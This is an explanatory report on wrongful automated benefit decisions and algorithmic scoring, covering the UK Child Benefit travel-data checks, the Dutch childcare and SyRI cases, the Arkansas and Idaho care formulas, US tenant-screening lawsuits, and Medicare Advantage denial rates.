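Some people kept losing benefits after they were cleared of fraud. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) described a woman who had been cleared by Michigan's unemployment agency but was still losing nearly $300 from her benefits every two weeks toward an alleged debt of almost $2,600. A lawyer told the outlet he got calls every day from people with similar problems, even though staff now reviewed every fraud accusation.

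### Flights without a return

In the United Kingdom, the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. A parent who moves abroad usually loses the right to it. HMRC might hear nothing from a parent between a child's birth and 16th birthday, so it can keep paying for years after a family has left. To find such families, HMRC asked the Home Office, the interior ministry, to match claimants against airline passenger data and return the names of those who seemed to have spent 12 weeks or more abroad.

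The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes a pilot that HMRC ran in 2024 with a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Experienced staff first checked HMRC's payroll records for signs that each flagged parent was still working in the UK, and dropped the cases where they found any. HMRC suspended payment to the remaining 3,656 parents and asked for proof of residence. It concluded that 61% were ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks, and took this as support for suspending payments before making enquiries. By that count, the pilot had also suspended payment to about 1,400 parents who were entitled to it.

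HMRC expanded the program in August 2025 with temporary workers because the experienced staff were not available. Managers judged the payroll check too complicated for these workers and moved it to the end of the process. For trips to most European countries, parents now got a 14-page form with 73 questions. The Home Office also unintentionally searched five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC noticed only later. By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants.

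The travel data included people who had booked a flight but never boarded it. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data* described a mother who was recorded as leaving on a flight when she was in the hospital with sepsis and had never checked in. The match used only flights, so anyone who flew out and came home by ferry or train seemed to have stayed abroad. People in Northern Ireland often fly through Dublin and cross the land border, where the UK collects no passenger data. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* reported that a mother in Belfast lost her benefit after a short trip to Italy. In some cases, the absence that raised suspicion was before the child was born.

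To get the money back, most parents had to send return tickets, three months of bank statements, a letter from the child's school or nursery, and a medical record or doctor's letter. The forms for European travelers also asked about their partner's work, nationality and residence. HMRC had predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible families.

As of April 2026, HMRC had found 9,010 of the claimants (38%) ineligible. It had confirmed 8,829 as eligible and cleared another 5,327 because payroll records showed them working in the UK. Those confirmed or cleared made up 59% of the families whose money it had stopped, compared with 63% in earlier press reports. The remaining 3% were still waiting for a final decision.

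Neither main figure is exact. HMRC let people confirm by phone, without documents, that they lived in the UK, so the 59% may include some who lived abroad. It stopped paying parents who never answered, so the 38% may include eligible families who missed the letter or gave up.

HMRC told the auditors that it had made no automated decisions, because staff had opened each case and suspended each payment. But those staff were relying on matched travel data, which the Home Office had warned could not show where anyone lived. HMRC could have checked its own payroll records, which might have cleared thousands of these parents.

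HMRC began to repair the damage within two to four weeks. It stopped opening cases at the end of October, apologized, restored the payroll check, and by mid-November had automatically resumed payments to the 5,327 claimants who passed it. By the end of December it had finished 93% of eligible families' cases, but it could not say how long families had gone without money on average. It paid only 51 people compensation, totaling £3,200.

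The program still found thousands of payments that should have stopped. HMRC estimated that the first expansion saved £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had expected for the year. It relaunched the program in March 2026. The National Audit Office blamed weak oversight, since no single official was responsible for the program. It concluded that HMRC should keep trying new ways to use data but manage the risks better.

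### Who had to prove what

The three agencies all had a legitimate reason to look for overpayments, and all asked claimants for evidence that somebody else could have supplied.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | UK Child Benefit, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agency inferred | The person had underreported income | The person had hidden wages on purpose | The parent had left the country |
| What the person had to show | What they earned in particular fortnights, years earlier | That they had not committed fraud, without knowing the reason for the accusation | That they had come home, or never left |
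| What happened if they didn't | A debt | A debt, a fraud penalty and seizures | The suspended benefit ended for good |
| Who had better evidence | Employers, whom the department could ask | Employers, who knew the weekly wages | HMRC, in its payroll records |

Asking the claimant first can make sense because she knows where she lives and when she worked, and may be able to settle the matter in one phone call. HMRC argued that questioning a small, suspicious group was less of a burden than making all 6.9 million families regularly reconfirm their eligibility. That is true, but the size of the burden depends on how many people in that group are innocent and what happens to them while they answer.

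Under Robodebt, people needed payslips to disprove their debts, and many no longer had them. People with the same earnings could escape the debt or not, depending on whether they had kept their records. Justice Murphy wrote of the "profound asymmetry" in resources and information between claimants and the government, and held that the government should have made sure of its legal basis before demanding money. MiDAS was worse in one respect, because workers who did not know why they were accused could not work out which document would disprove the accusation.

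Michigan's later review moved the burden of proof back to the state. If an employer's weekly figures did not support the fraud finding, or never arrived, the agency reversed it. Requiring this proof probably also cleared some people who had concealed wages.

HMRC asks less of parents in its 2026 relaunch than it did in 2025, but those it contacts must still show that they live in the UK. It now asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four. It first checks its payroll records and includes ferry and rail trips in the match. It then gives the parent a month to reply and keeps paying in the meantime. It suspends the benefit only if the parent doesn't reply, and the parent then has another month to send evidence before HMRC decides. HMRC opened 5,240 cases in the last full week of October 2025. When it restarted, it set a limit of 50 new cases a week, which it raised to 100 in the second half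 of April.

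## What happened when agencies scored claimants or set their care by formula?

Parents who lost Child Benefit because there was no record of their return flight could at least show a boarding pass. A risk score is harder to dispute because it is based on how closely people resemble others whose claims turned out to be wrong. Dutch agencies used such scores to decide whom to investigate. In the United States, Arkansas and Idaho used formulas to decide how much care a disabled person would get.

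### The Dutch childcare scandal

Dutch parents who work or study can claim back part of the cost of registered childcare, from a third for high earners to 96% for the poorest. The tax office pays in advance and works out the exact amount later, so families may have to repay some of it. From 2011 the government enforced these rules more and more harshly because it feared fraud. In 2013 the tax office added a risk classification model, which scored how likely each application was to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs the model from government papers and an investigation by the Dutch data protection regulator.

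The model gave points for several dozen risk factors. Its developers had compared correct and incorrect past applications, so a new application scored high if it resembled the incorrect ones. The model also adjusted its own scoring over time, without anyone reprogramming it. The tax office approved low-scoring applications automatically. It sent the highest-scoring ones to an official and stopped the parents' payments. The official received no explanation for the high scores.

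One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and not being one raised the score. The government told Amnesty that this did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. That is hard to defend, because the question sorts people by nationality even if it treats all non-citizens alike.

The rest of the harm came from officials' decisions and the rules they worked under. Officials could label a parent a fraudster for even a small error. They also singled out foreigners without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Parents who asked which document was missing often got no answer. The tax office had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to seize money whether or not the accusation was right.

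The repayment rule did the most damage. The tax office could demand back the whole benefit over a missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late or partial payment of the parents' own share. If childcare cost a family €12,000 a year, the state covered 90%, and the parents paid only €900 of their €1,200 share, they owed the full €10,800. A proportionate rule would have cost them a few hundred euros. Poorer families owed more than richer ones for the same mistake because they had received more. The tax office read the law as requiring full repayment, and the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted that reading until October 2019.

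The tax office also denied some parents labeled fraudsters the usual way of coping with such a debt, which was to pay in installments. If a parent had received more than €10,000 in a year or had to repay more than €3,000, the tax office assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking and rejected the request. It used the €3,000 threshold only to process thousands of requests for payment plans faster. Some families lost their jobs, homes or marriages.

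A model without the citizenship question would have selected different parents, but they would have faced the same demands. Under a proportionate repayment rule, a biased selection would still have been unjust, but most families would have received only an unpleasant letter and a small bill. It's unclear how many of the harmed families the model selected. Officials chose some of them in groups, including 232 families whom fraud investigators targeted because they used the same childminding agency. The National Ombudsman criticized the treatment of these families in 2017.

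### Fines, a resignation and a long repair

A parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month. It admitted that the tax office was more likely to investigate parents with a foreign or second nationality.

The data protection regulator fined the tax office twice. The first fine, €2.75 million in 2021, was for processing data on childcare applicants' dual nationality. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reported that the regulator called this "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper." The tax office said it had stopped using the data in its model in October 2018 and deleted it by mid-2020. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons wondered what such a fine achieves, since taxpayers fund both the tax office and the budget that receives the money. The second fine, €3.7 million in 2022, was for a blacklist of suspected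 fraudsters. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reported that the list often contained wrong details, and that the tax office had told staff to treat nationality and appearance as signs of risk.

The government promised each victim at least €30,000. It had expected several thousand victims, but more than 69,000 parents applied. Officials had assessed all the applications by the end of 2025, according to a February 2026 letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. About 44,000 parents received compensation. They received an average of about €40,400 each, more than €1.7 billion in total, according to the government's answers to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch Senate.

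In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of these parents had not been victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarizes the findings, which came from seven insiders and internal emails. The government had counted parents as victims if the tax office had stopped their payments without first writing to them. A government log of outgoing letters indicated that the office had written to many of them, but senior officials would not let assessors use the log. Government auditors had recently confirmed its accuracy.

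State secretary Sandra Palmen rejected the story in a letter to parliament, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She wrote that the log proves only that a standard letter went out, not how the parent responded or how the office treated them afterward. Officials weighed five signs of unfair treatment, including demands for too many documents and refusals over the slightest irregularity, so a parent might qualify on other grounds. Both accounts can be partly true, but the log could at least have narrowed the question. The state, which had once refused to believe parents, now accepted their word even where it had some evidence against it. Palmen ruled out reassessing the files because of the upheaval for parents, so the exact number of victims will probably stay unknown.

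Compensation for further losses, such as lost income or illness, is slow. By June 1, 2026 more than 20,000 parents had applied, and Palmen expected about 26,000. One committee would have needed another ten to twenty years to clear its queue, so the government moved parents to two faster routes. Four in five choose a foundation called SGH, which was closing about 300 cases a month but needs to close at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). The government's online desk can make an offer within a month, about a third of the time SGH takes. Parents who want payment for their full individual losses must show that the scandal caused those losses.

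Palmen aims to make every remaining parent an offer by the end of 2027. In October, Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported that the government was not expected to meet that deadline, and that a year's delay would cost about €200 million. The budget for the whole operation was heading toward €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

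### SyRI and the right to see the rules

In February 2020, while the childcare scandal was still unfolding, a Dutch court struck down the law behind another fraud-detection system, SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie). Municipalities, benefit agencies and the tax office could jointly ask the social affairs minister to link their files on people in a neighborhood. The software gave people points for risk indicators, more for rarer ones, and flagged anyone whose total passed a cutoff. Analysts at the labor inspectorate reviewed the flagged cases, and the minister then sent the agencies a report on each person who seemed worth investigating. Nobody told people about these reports unless they asked.

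Civil liberties groups, a trade union and two writers argued that SyRI violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. In The Hague District Court's *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020), the judges agreed with the government on several points. They accepted that welfare fraud, which the state put at €500 million to €1 billion, was serious enough to justify some intrusion, and rejected the argument that the state had to prove SyRI effective beforehand.

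The law failed in court because nobody outside could check how SyRI worked. The law did not set out which facts counted as signs of risk, what kind of algorithm combined them, or how the inspectorate tested the model. The state told the court that SyRI used a simple decision tree and validated indicators, but the judges could not confirm either. They found it hard to see how a person could defend themselves against a report produced this way. The data could include tax, work, housing and benefit records, and the judges could hardly think of any personal data that the law excluded. No independent body reviewed a project before it began.

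The court ruled against the state because SyRI was too secret, so opponents did not have to prove bias. It did not find that SyRI discriminated. The state had used the software only in so-called problem districts, which the judges did not consider unlawful in itself. But they saw a risk that it would link poverty or an immigrant background with fraud, and could not tell whether the safeguards removed that risk. The analysts' review did not satisfy them because how analysts made the final selection was also secret. The judgment applied to the law "in its current form," which left room for a more open version. The government did not appeal.

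### Testing Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam's welfare model is one of the few that outsiders have been able to run. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, spent two years trying to get the training data, model file and code for a welfare scoring system, and published the results in 2023 with the magazine WIRED. Rotterdam had used the model to score about 30,000 welfare recipients a year from 2017 to 2021. The city released the code and the model file, and accidentally included the training data in the files for some charts.

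The model used machine learning. It combined 500 decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no questions, learned from the records of 12,707 people the city had already investigated. It used 315 pieces of information, including age, mental health history, relationships, command of Dutch and caseworkers' impressions of a person's appearance. It gave each recipient a score between 0 and 1, and those with the highest scores were candidates for investigation.

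The reporters fed people's records into the model, changed one characteristic while holding the others constant, and compared the scores. If changing only the sex on a man's record to female raises his score, sex has affected the result. They also changed several characteristics together, because in a decision tree one answer determines which questions come next, so a detail that lowers one person's score can raise another's. Women, parents, young people and those with weak Dutch or money troubles tended to score higher.

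This method shows what the model responds to, but not whether it is right. Parents might really make more mistakes on their forms, since their circumstances are more complicated. The training data could not settle that, because it contained only people the city had chosen to investigate, partly on the basis of earlier suspicions. The model also predicted poorly. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the results for the reporters, compared it to random guessing. An inaccurate model offers little benefit to justify treating groups differently. The city had stopped using the model in 2021 after its own audit office warned of possible bias, and it deserves some credit for handing the model over when other cities kept theirs secret.

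### Bias without a question about origin

A model can be biased even if it doesn't use nationality. DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, gives larger grants to students who live away from their parents, and it scored students to find those lying about their address. The score used the type of course, the student's age and the distance to the parents' home. Vocational students and students living close to their parents scored higher. Both traits are more common among students with a migration background, and inspectors visited those students disproportionately often. The government apologized and set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) calls the algorithm discriminatory.

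In Sweden, the Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to choose which parents to investigate over payments for staying home with a sick child. In November 2024 Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an analysis of the agency's selections from 2017. The agency refused to disclose the model, but they had data on the people the model had picked and others the agency had checked at random. The random group gives some idea of how often each kind of parent makes mistakes, information that was missing in Rotterdam. The system disproportionately flagged women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and those without a degree, and it was bad at finding men and high earners who had claimed wrongly. The agency replied that the system complied with Swedish law.

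The Swedish design tests fairness better and doesn't require the source code. An agency that checks a random sample of claims can run the comparison itself every year. Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer model and tested it before launch. In May 2026 a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

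### Arkansas: from a nurse to a tier

Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, needs help getting out of bed, using the toilet and eating. A nurse assessed her and set her home care at 56 hours a week, which Arkansas's Medicaid program paid for. In 2016, after the state had changed its method, an assessor entered Dobbs's answers into a computer, which allotted her 32 hours even though her condition had not improved.

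The software grouped people by how much care similar people had used in the past. It used only about 60 answers from a long questionnaire to place each person in one of 23 tiers, and everyone in a tier received the same number of hours. The state defended the change as more consistent than letting individual nurses set the hours. Some people gained hours. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who helped develop the system, said its purpose was to distribute limited care fairly, not to calculate how much a person needed.

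When a formula sorts people into tiers, a small difference in the answers can greatly change the care they get. Suppose the software adds up points for the help a person needs with moving in bed, getting into a chair, using the toilet and eating, and the higher of two tiers starts at 14 points. If an assessor decides that a woman needs "some" help with eating where a colleague would have put "a lot," she may score 13 and lose hours of care every day. An answer that doesn't move her across a boundary doesn't change her hours, however much it matters to her. Kevin De Liban, the legal aid lawyer who fought the system, described an assessor who recorded no foot problems for a man because his foot had been amputated.

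The software also contained mistakes, which came to light during the lawsuit because lawyers could question the people who built and ran the system. The vendor had installed a version that did not properly account for diabetes. A separate error in the coding of cerebral palsy gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. Patients could not have found these errors from their letters, and nurses could no longer override a figure that looked absurd.

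Bradley Ledgerwood, who also has cerebral palsy, and other patients sued in state court and won on procedural grounds. Arkansas law required the agency to notify the public of a new rule and take comments, and its notice had not made clear that a formula would replace the nurses' judgment. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld an order blocking the system for these patients. Patients had described going without food, sitting in soiled clothes and getting sores because nobody was there to turn them. In May 2018 the trial judge struck down the rule, and when the agency tried to bring the system back by emergency rule, he blocked that too. The courts did not rule out setting hours by formula. In 2019 the state introduced a new assessment run by Optum, NaviHealth's parent.

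### Idaho: a formula built on bad records

Idaho's formula set yearly dollar budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. An evaluator filled in an inventory of a person's needs, and a spreadsheet multiplied the answers by fixed weights and added the results. In 2011 many people received letters saying that their budgets had fallen sharply, without a proper explanation. When they asked how the state had calculated the new budgets, officials at first refused to release the formula, calling it a trade secret. They sued in federal court, represented by the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, and in *K.W. v. Armstrong* Judge Lynn Winmill ordered the state to hand over the formula.

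The weights came from a statistical analysis of past records. The state had thrown out about two-thirds of those records because they were incomplete or obviously wrong. The remaining third did not represent the state properly, and nobody had established that it was more accurate than the discarded records. The state had also failed to update the formula with newer data. Unlike a mistake in one person's file, which harms that person, an error in the data used to set the weights slightly distorts the budgets of everyone the state assesses afterward.

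In March 2016 Winmill ruled that the budget formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily, violating their right to due process. The state argued that anyone whose budget was too small could appeal. Winmill found this inadequate, because people with developmental disabilities could hardly contest a figure they did not understand without an explanation and someone to help them. The ruling went further than the one in Arkansas, where the state lost because of how it had introduced its system. Idaho lost after experts had examined the data behind its formula, whereas the judges in the SyRI case never got to see the model.

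A 2017 settlement covered about 4,000 people. The state agreed to develop a new formula with the participants' involvement and to protect their budgets in the meantime.

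## How are automated tools used against tenants?

Most of the documented evidence on landlords' software concerns refused rental applications, with less on repairs, deposits and evictions. Much of the detail comes from two American lawsuits against SafeRent Solutions, one of them filed under its former name, CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions.

### From the application to the report

A landlord enters an applicant's personal details into a screening company's program, which searches many databases for matching records. Hundreds of companies sell this service, according to guidance from the US housing department, HUD (2024), and together they earn about $1 billion a year. They draw on credit reports and public court records, and some buy more records from courts and data brokers. Their reports tend to include eviction cases regardless of outcome, and criminal records as minor as traffic tickets.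 Some also list medical debts, student loans or the number of phone numbers a person has had.

A tenant-screening program that accepts loose matches can attach a stranger's eviction to an applicant with a similar name. Some purchased records are also not updated after the sale, so a report may include a charge that a court has since dismissed.

Some tenant screening reports list every record, while others give only a "pass" or "fail." Some include a score, or a recommendation to accept or refuse the applicant. The landlord, the screening company or both may set the standard for that recommendation, such as a credit score above 700. Screening companies disclose little about how their software works, including how much it relies on AI. Some programs may only gather records, but others may use machine learning to assess applicants by how closely they resemble past tenants who faced eviction,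 much as Rotterdam scored welfare recipients.

The applicant sees the least of how a screening decision is made. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on background reports, a landlord who refuses an applicant because of a report must tell her so, and she can then ask the screening company for her file. In GAO's *Rental Housing* (2025), advocacy groups warn that an algorithm can recommend a refusal without revealing which data it used or how it weighed them. Even a willing landlord may then be unable to explain the decision.

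Landlords have sound reasons to screen applicants, since they want tenants who will pay the rent and some applicants use false names or fabricated pay stubs. Screening companies also advertise that software is less likely to discriminate than a person. This may well be true, since landlords discriminated long before they had software. *A Home for Digital Equity*, an article in the California Law Review, notes that landlords have always relied on imperfect proxies for a good tenant, and that in the United States these proxies very often correlate with race.

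### A score that ignored the rent subsidy

Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, two Black renters, had housing vouchers, a public subsidy that a local housing agency pays directly to the landlord. In May 2022 they sued SafeRent and a property manager in Massachusetts, saying they were denied apartments because of low SafeRent scores. Their lawyers describe the case in Cohen Milstein's *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*. The score drew on credit history, including debts unrelated to rent, but did not account for vouchers, and landlords could not adjust it.

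A housing voucher covers more than 73% of the rent on average. On a $2,000 apartment, the tenant would owe about $540 a month and the housing agency would pay the rest. A poor credit record may help predict whether someone will pay $2,000 a month, but it is much worse at predicting whether a voucher holder's landlord will be paid.

The renters mainly argued disparate impact, meaning that a rule can break the Fair Housing Act if it harms one racial group more than others without good reason, whatever its maker intended. They cited a study in which the median credit score was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. A score based partly on credit history would tend to reproduce that gap.

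A HUD regulation sets three steps for such a case. The renter must first show that the practice causes the disparity. The company must then show that it needs the practice for a legitimate purpose. If the company succeeds, the renter can still win by proposing a less discriminatory practice that serves the same purpose. A score that counted the voucher was an obvious candidate. The case never got that far, so no court examined how large the racial gap in SafeRent's own scores was or how well the scores predicted unpaid rent.

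SafeRent argued that it was not liable because landlords made the final decision (Fortune, 2024). The Justice Department and HUD backed the renters in a January 2023 filing. That July, Judge Angel Kelley let the fair-housing claims proceed, holding that the renters had adequately alleged that landlords relied on the score alone. She dismissed their claims under a state consumer protection law.

SafeRent settled for $2.275 million, and Kelley gave final approval on November 20, 2024. The settlement covers people in Massachusetts, including Black and Hispanic voucher holders who had lost an apartment there because of their SafeRent score since May 2020 (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2024).

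SafeRent also agreed that for five years it would not give landlords a score, or an accept-or-decline recommendation based on one, for applicants with vouchers. Landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant has no voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). Jurimatic's *Mary Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC, et al* adds that SafeRent must train landlords in the new rules, and that it can bring back some scores only if the civil rights group National Fair Housing Alliance or a similar organization approves them.

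The changes may have held. Cohen Milstein now lists the case as closed and mentions no later dispute over compliance, though an audit would be much stronger evidence. The arrangement also depends on landlords certifying truthfully. Since the reported terms restrict scores and recommendations, a landlord can presumably still read a voucher holder's credit history and reject her because of it.

### "Record(s) Found"

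The other lawsuit was about CrimSAFE, which filters criminal records from more than 800 jurisdictions and makes no predictions. The landlord chooses which offenses count, whether charges count as well as convictions, and how far back to look, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges. *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols.* (2026), a decision by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, describes what happened to one family.

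In April 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a two-bedroom apartment in her building in Windham, Connecticut, so that her son Mikhail could live with her. He had suffered a traumatic brain injury the year before. The building's manager, WinnResidential, ran his name through the screening tool CrimSAFE and refused him after it returned "Record(s) Found."

WinnResidential's senior managers could see the details but had hidden them from leasing staff for fear that commissions would sway the staff's decisions. The staff did not tell Arroyo the reason and sent her to the screening company for the report, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut in *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023). A letter explaining her son's right to see his file never reached them.

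CoreLogic first told Arroyo that it needed a power of attorney, which Mikhail no longer had the capacity to grant. In November it agreed to accept the court certificate that made her his conservator, or legal guardian, but the copies she sent did not show the court's raised seal. In December, eight months after the refusal, WinnResidential told her that the reason was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. By April 2017 the charge was gone. In June, ten days after a hearing before Connecticut's human rights commission, WinnResidential let Mikhail move in.

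The report was accurate, but the leasing agent could see only that a record existed, not that it was an unproven shoplifting charge. CrimSAFE's message also asked the landlord to check whether the record was relevant, but the agent did not. WinnResidential told the commission that it did not know the facts behind such findings because it trusted CoreLogic's reports. CoreLogic maintained that WinnResidential had made the decision.

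Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center sued CoreLogic in 2018, arguing that refusals based on criminal records fall harder on Black and Hispanic applicants. In 2023 the trial judge held that the Fair Housing Act did not cover CoreLogic, because the landlord decided whom to accept, but ordered the company to pay damages for preventing Arroyo from getting her son's file for several months. In its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, the Justice Department urged the appeals court to overturn the fair-housing ruling.

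On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled for CoreLogic on every claim. Unlike the trial judge, it held that the Act can cover companies like CoreLogic, but it said Arroyo had to show that CoreLogic directly caused the refusal. WinnResidential had chosen the filter's settings, decided which staff saw the details, and turned Mikhail down. Arroyo argued that CoreLogic could have left out old records and charges that never led to a conviction. The court replied that federal law allows companies to report charges for up to seven years. It also reversed the damages award because Arroyo had never supplied a valid copy of the certificate. It did not decide whether WinnResidential's own policy was discriminatory.

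The court also threw out the housing center's claim, holding that an organization cannot gain the right to sue by spending money to oppose a product. This may matter as much as the ruling on causation, because the case lasted almost eight years and few renters could sustain one that long without an organization's support.

CoreLogic's victory does not mean that SafeRent would have won. Judge Kelley decided only whether the renters' allegations were enough for the SafeRent case to continue, while CoreLogic won after a ten-day trial. The products also differ, because landlords set CrimSAFE's filter themselves but could not alter a SafeRent score. On the appeals court's reasoning, a company that judges applicants itself faces more legal risk than one that lets the landlord choose the settings. Screening companies could respond by offering landlords more settings, which would protect the companies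 even if most landlords never changed the defaults.

### Errors, and the wait to correct them

From January 2019 to September 2022, renters and others sent the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, about 26,700 complaints about tenant screening. About 17,200 of them, nearly two-thirds, were about inaccurate information, GAO reported. These included complaints about records that did not belong in people's reports and outdated records that companies could no longer legally include. The complaints don't measure what share of all reports contain errors, and many people with an inaccurate report never see it.

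Federal agencies have also taken screening companies to court. In 2020 they accused AppFolio of reporting incorrect and obsolete eviction and arrest records, some more than seven years old. In 2023 they accused a TransUnion subsidiary of reporting sealed or incorrect eviction records and of refusing to tell renters where the information came from. A renter who doesn't know the source can correct one company's report while the same mistake keeps appearing in other companies' reports. The Federal Trade Commission separately accused five companies of presenting things like traffic violations as criminal records. All these cases ended in settlements or agreed court orders requiring the companies to change their practices.

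To dispute an error, an applicant has to get her file, find the mistake and send the screening company her objection, ideally with proof such as a court's dismissal order. The Fair Credit Reporting Act generally gives the company 30 days to investigate, but it does not require the landlord to hold the apartment in the meantime, and a landlord with other applicants has little reason to. By the time the company corrects the error, she may have lost the apartment, and the correction will help only with later applications.

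Three screening companies told GAO that they correct mistakes once a renter or landlord reports them. One also lets renters check their information and add comments before they apply, while a correction could still prevent a denial. But a right to correct errors would not have helped Mikhail Arroyo, whose record accurately showed an unproven shoplifting charge. He needed someone at WinnResidential to consider whether the charge mattered.

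### Before and after the application

Software can also keep renters from finding out about a home, which leaves them with no refusal to dispute. In 2019 HUD accused Meta of letting advertisers use protected traits to choose who saw housing ads, for example by hiding an ad from women. The Justice Department sued in 2022, alleging that Meta's own algorithms also used traits such as race and sex to choose an ad's audience. Meta settled and agreed to drop one of its targeting tools and build a system to reduce racial and other disparities in who sees housing ads.

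Existing tenants can face screening too. HUD noted that some landlords use screening reports to decide whether to renew leases, for instance after a new owner takes over a building. Some buildings, including public housing, use facial recognition to control entry. Advocacy groups told GAO that the technology makes more errors with Black women, which could repeatedly lock some residents out, and that landlords could use the footage to support a fine or an eviction. GAO reported these as concerns, not as documented cases.

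### The guidance HUD took down

In April 2024 HUD explained how the Fair Housing Act applies to tenant screening, including screening with AI. It said that landlords remain responsible for their decisions even if they hand the screening to a company. It said that screening companies could be liable too, and that giving the landlord a score or recommendation was often enough involvement. The Second Circuit has since taken a narrower view of screening companies' liability.

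HUD also recommended that landlords let applicants challenge the relevance of a record as well as its accuracy, and that companies give all the relevant information behind a refusal, especially when AI makes the refusal hard to explain. WinnResidential's leasing staff could not have followed that advice, because their company hid the record from them.

By February 2025 HUD had removed the guidance from its website. The next month, officials told GAO that they had taken it down as part of a review of all guidance under an executive order. HUD also told GAO that it was only updating the website and that the guidance remained in effect.

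HUD has since withdrawn many related documents. In September 2025, Gibbs (2025), a senior HUD official, withdrew nine in *Notice of the Withdrawal of FHEO Guidance Documents*, including guidance on criminal records and on housing ads. HUD's *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026) confirmed eight of these withdrawals in April, and HUD announced 13 more in July (Williams, 2026, *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents*). The tenant-screening guidance is on none of these lists, so it may formally still be in effect. But Gibbs wrote that HUD would keep links to guidance that still applies, and HUD had taken this document down months earlier. Gibbs also wrote that HUD would give low priority to enforcement against companies that did not follow withdrawn guidance.

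The guidance was never binding, and the laws it explained have not changed. The Legal Defense Fund's *Federal Guidelines and Protections You Need to Know About* notes that courts may still find such documents persuasive and that renters keep their right to dispute false information.

In January 2026, HUD proposed going further by deleting its disparate-impact regulation, which contains the three steps, and leaving disparate-impact liability to the courts, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). When HUD (2026) reopened the proposal for comment in August, it argued more broadly that liability for unintended effects pushes organizations to take race into account to avoid lawsuits. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so renters could still sue without the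 regulation, but they would have less reason to expect the support from HUD that Louis and Douglas had. On September 17, 2026, 14 state attorneys general announced that they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections, including those in housing, according to NFHA (2026).

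## How often are automated denials wrong?

Complaints about tenant-screening reports leave out mistakes that nobody reported, and so does the evidence on most automated denials. There are three ways to account for them, and each distorts the answer differently.

The easiest way to estimate the error rate is to count reversals on appeal, since insurers and agencies already keep the numbers. But claimants choose which denials to appeal, and doctors more readily write letters for patients with strong cases, so appealed denials are probably wrong more often than the rest. The organization that denied the claim also often judges the first appeal, and it may reverse or uphold the denial for reasons unrelated to the rules.

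An auditor can instead draw a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed, and check each file against the rules. This is the only way to estimate the wrongful denial rate directly without reopening every denial. Audits are expensive, so samples tend to be small. The auditor also sees only what is in the file, so if a doctor never sent in a test result, a denial can look correct even though the rules cover the treatment.

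An agency can also reopen every past case, as Michigan did with its fraud findings. This removes sampling error, but agencies usually do it only after a scandal, so complete reviews tend to cover unusually bad systems. The error rate they find also depends on which side has the burden of proof. Michigan, for example, cleared claimants when an employer's record was missing.

### 380,000 reversals

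Medicare Advantage insurers must report their denials and appeals to the government, and KFF totals the figures each year. In 2024 the insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests and denied 4.1 million in whole or in part. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, or about 470,000. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials, or about 380,000.

It is tempting to conclude that four in five denials were wrong. But 380,000 reversals are only 9.3% of 4.1 million denials, and the true rate depends on the 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed:

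wrongful denial rate = 9.3% + (88.5% × share of unappealed denials that were wrong)

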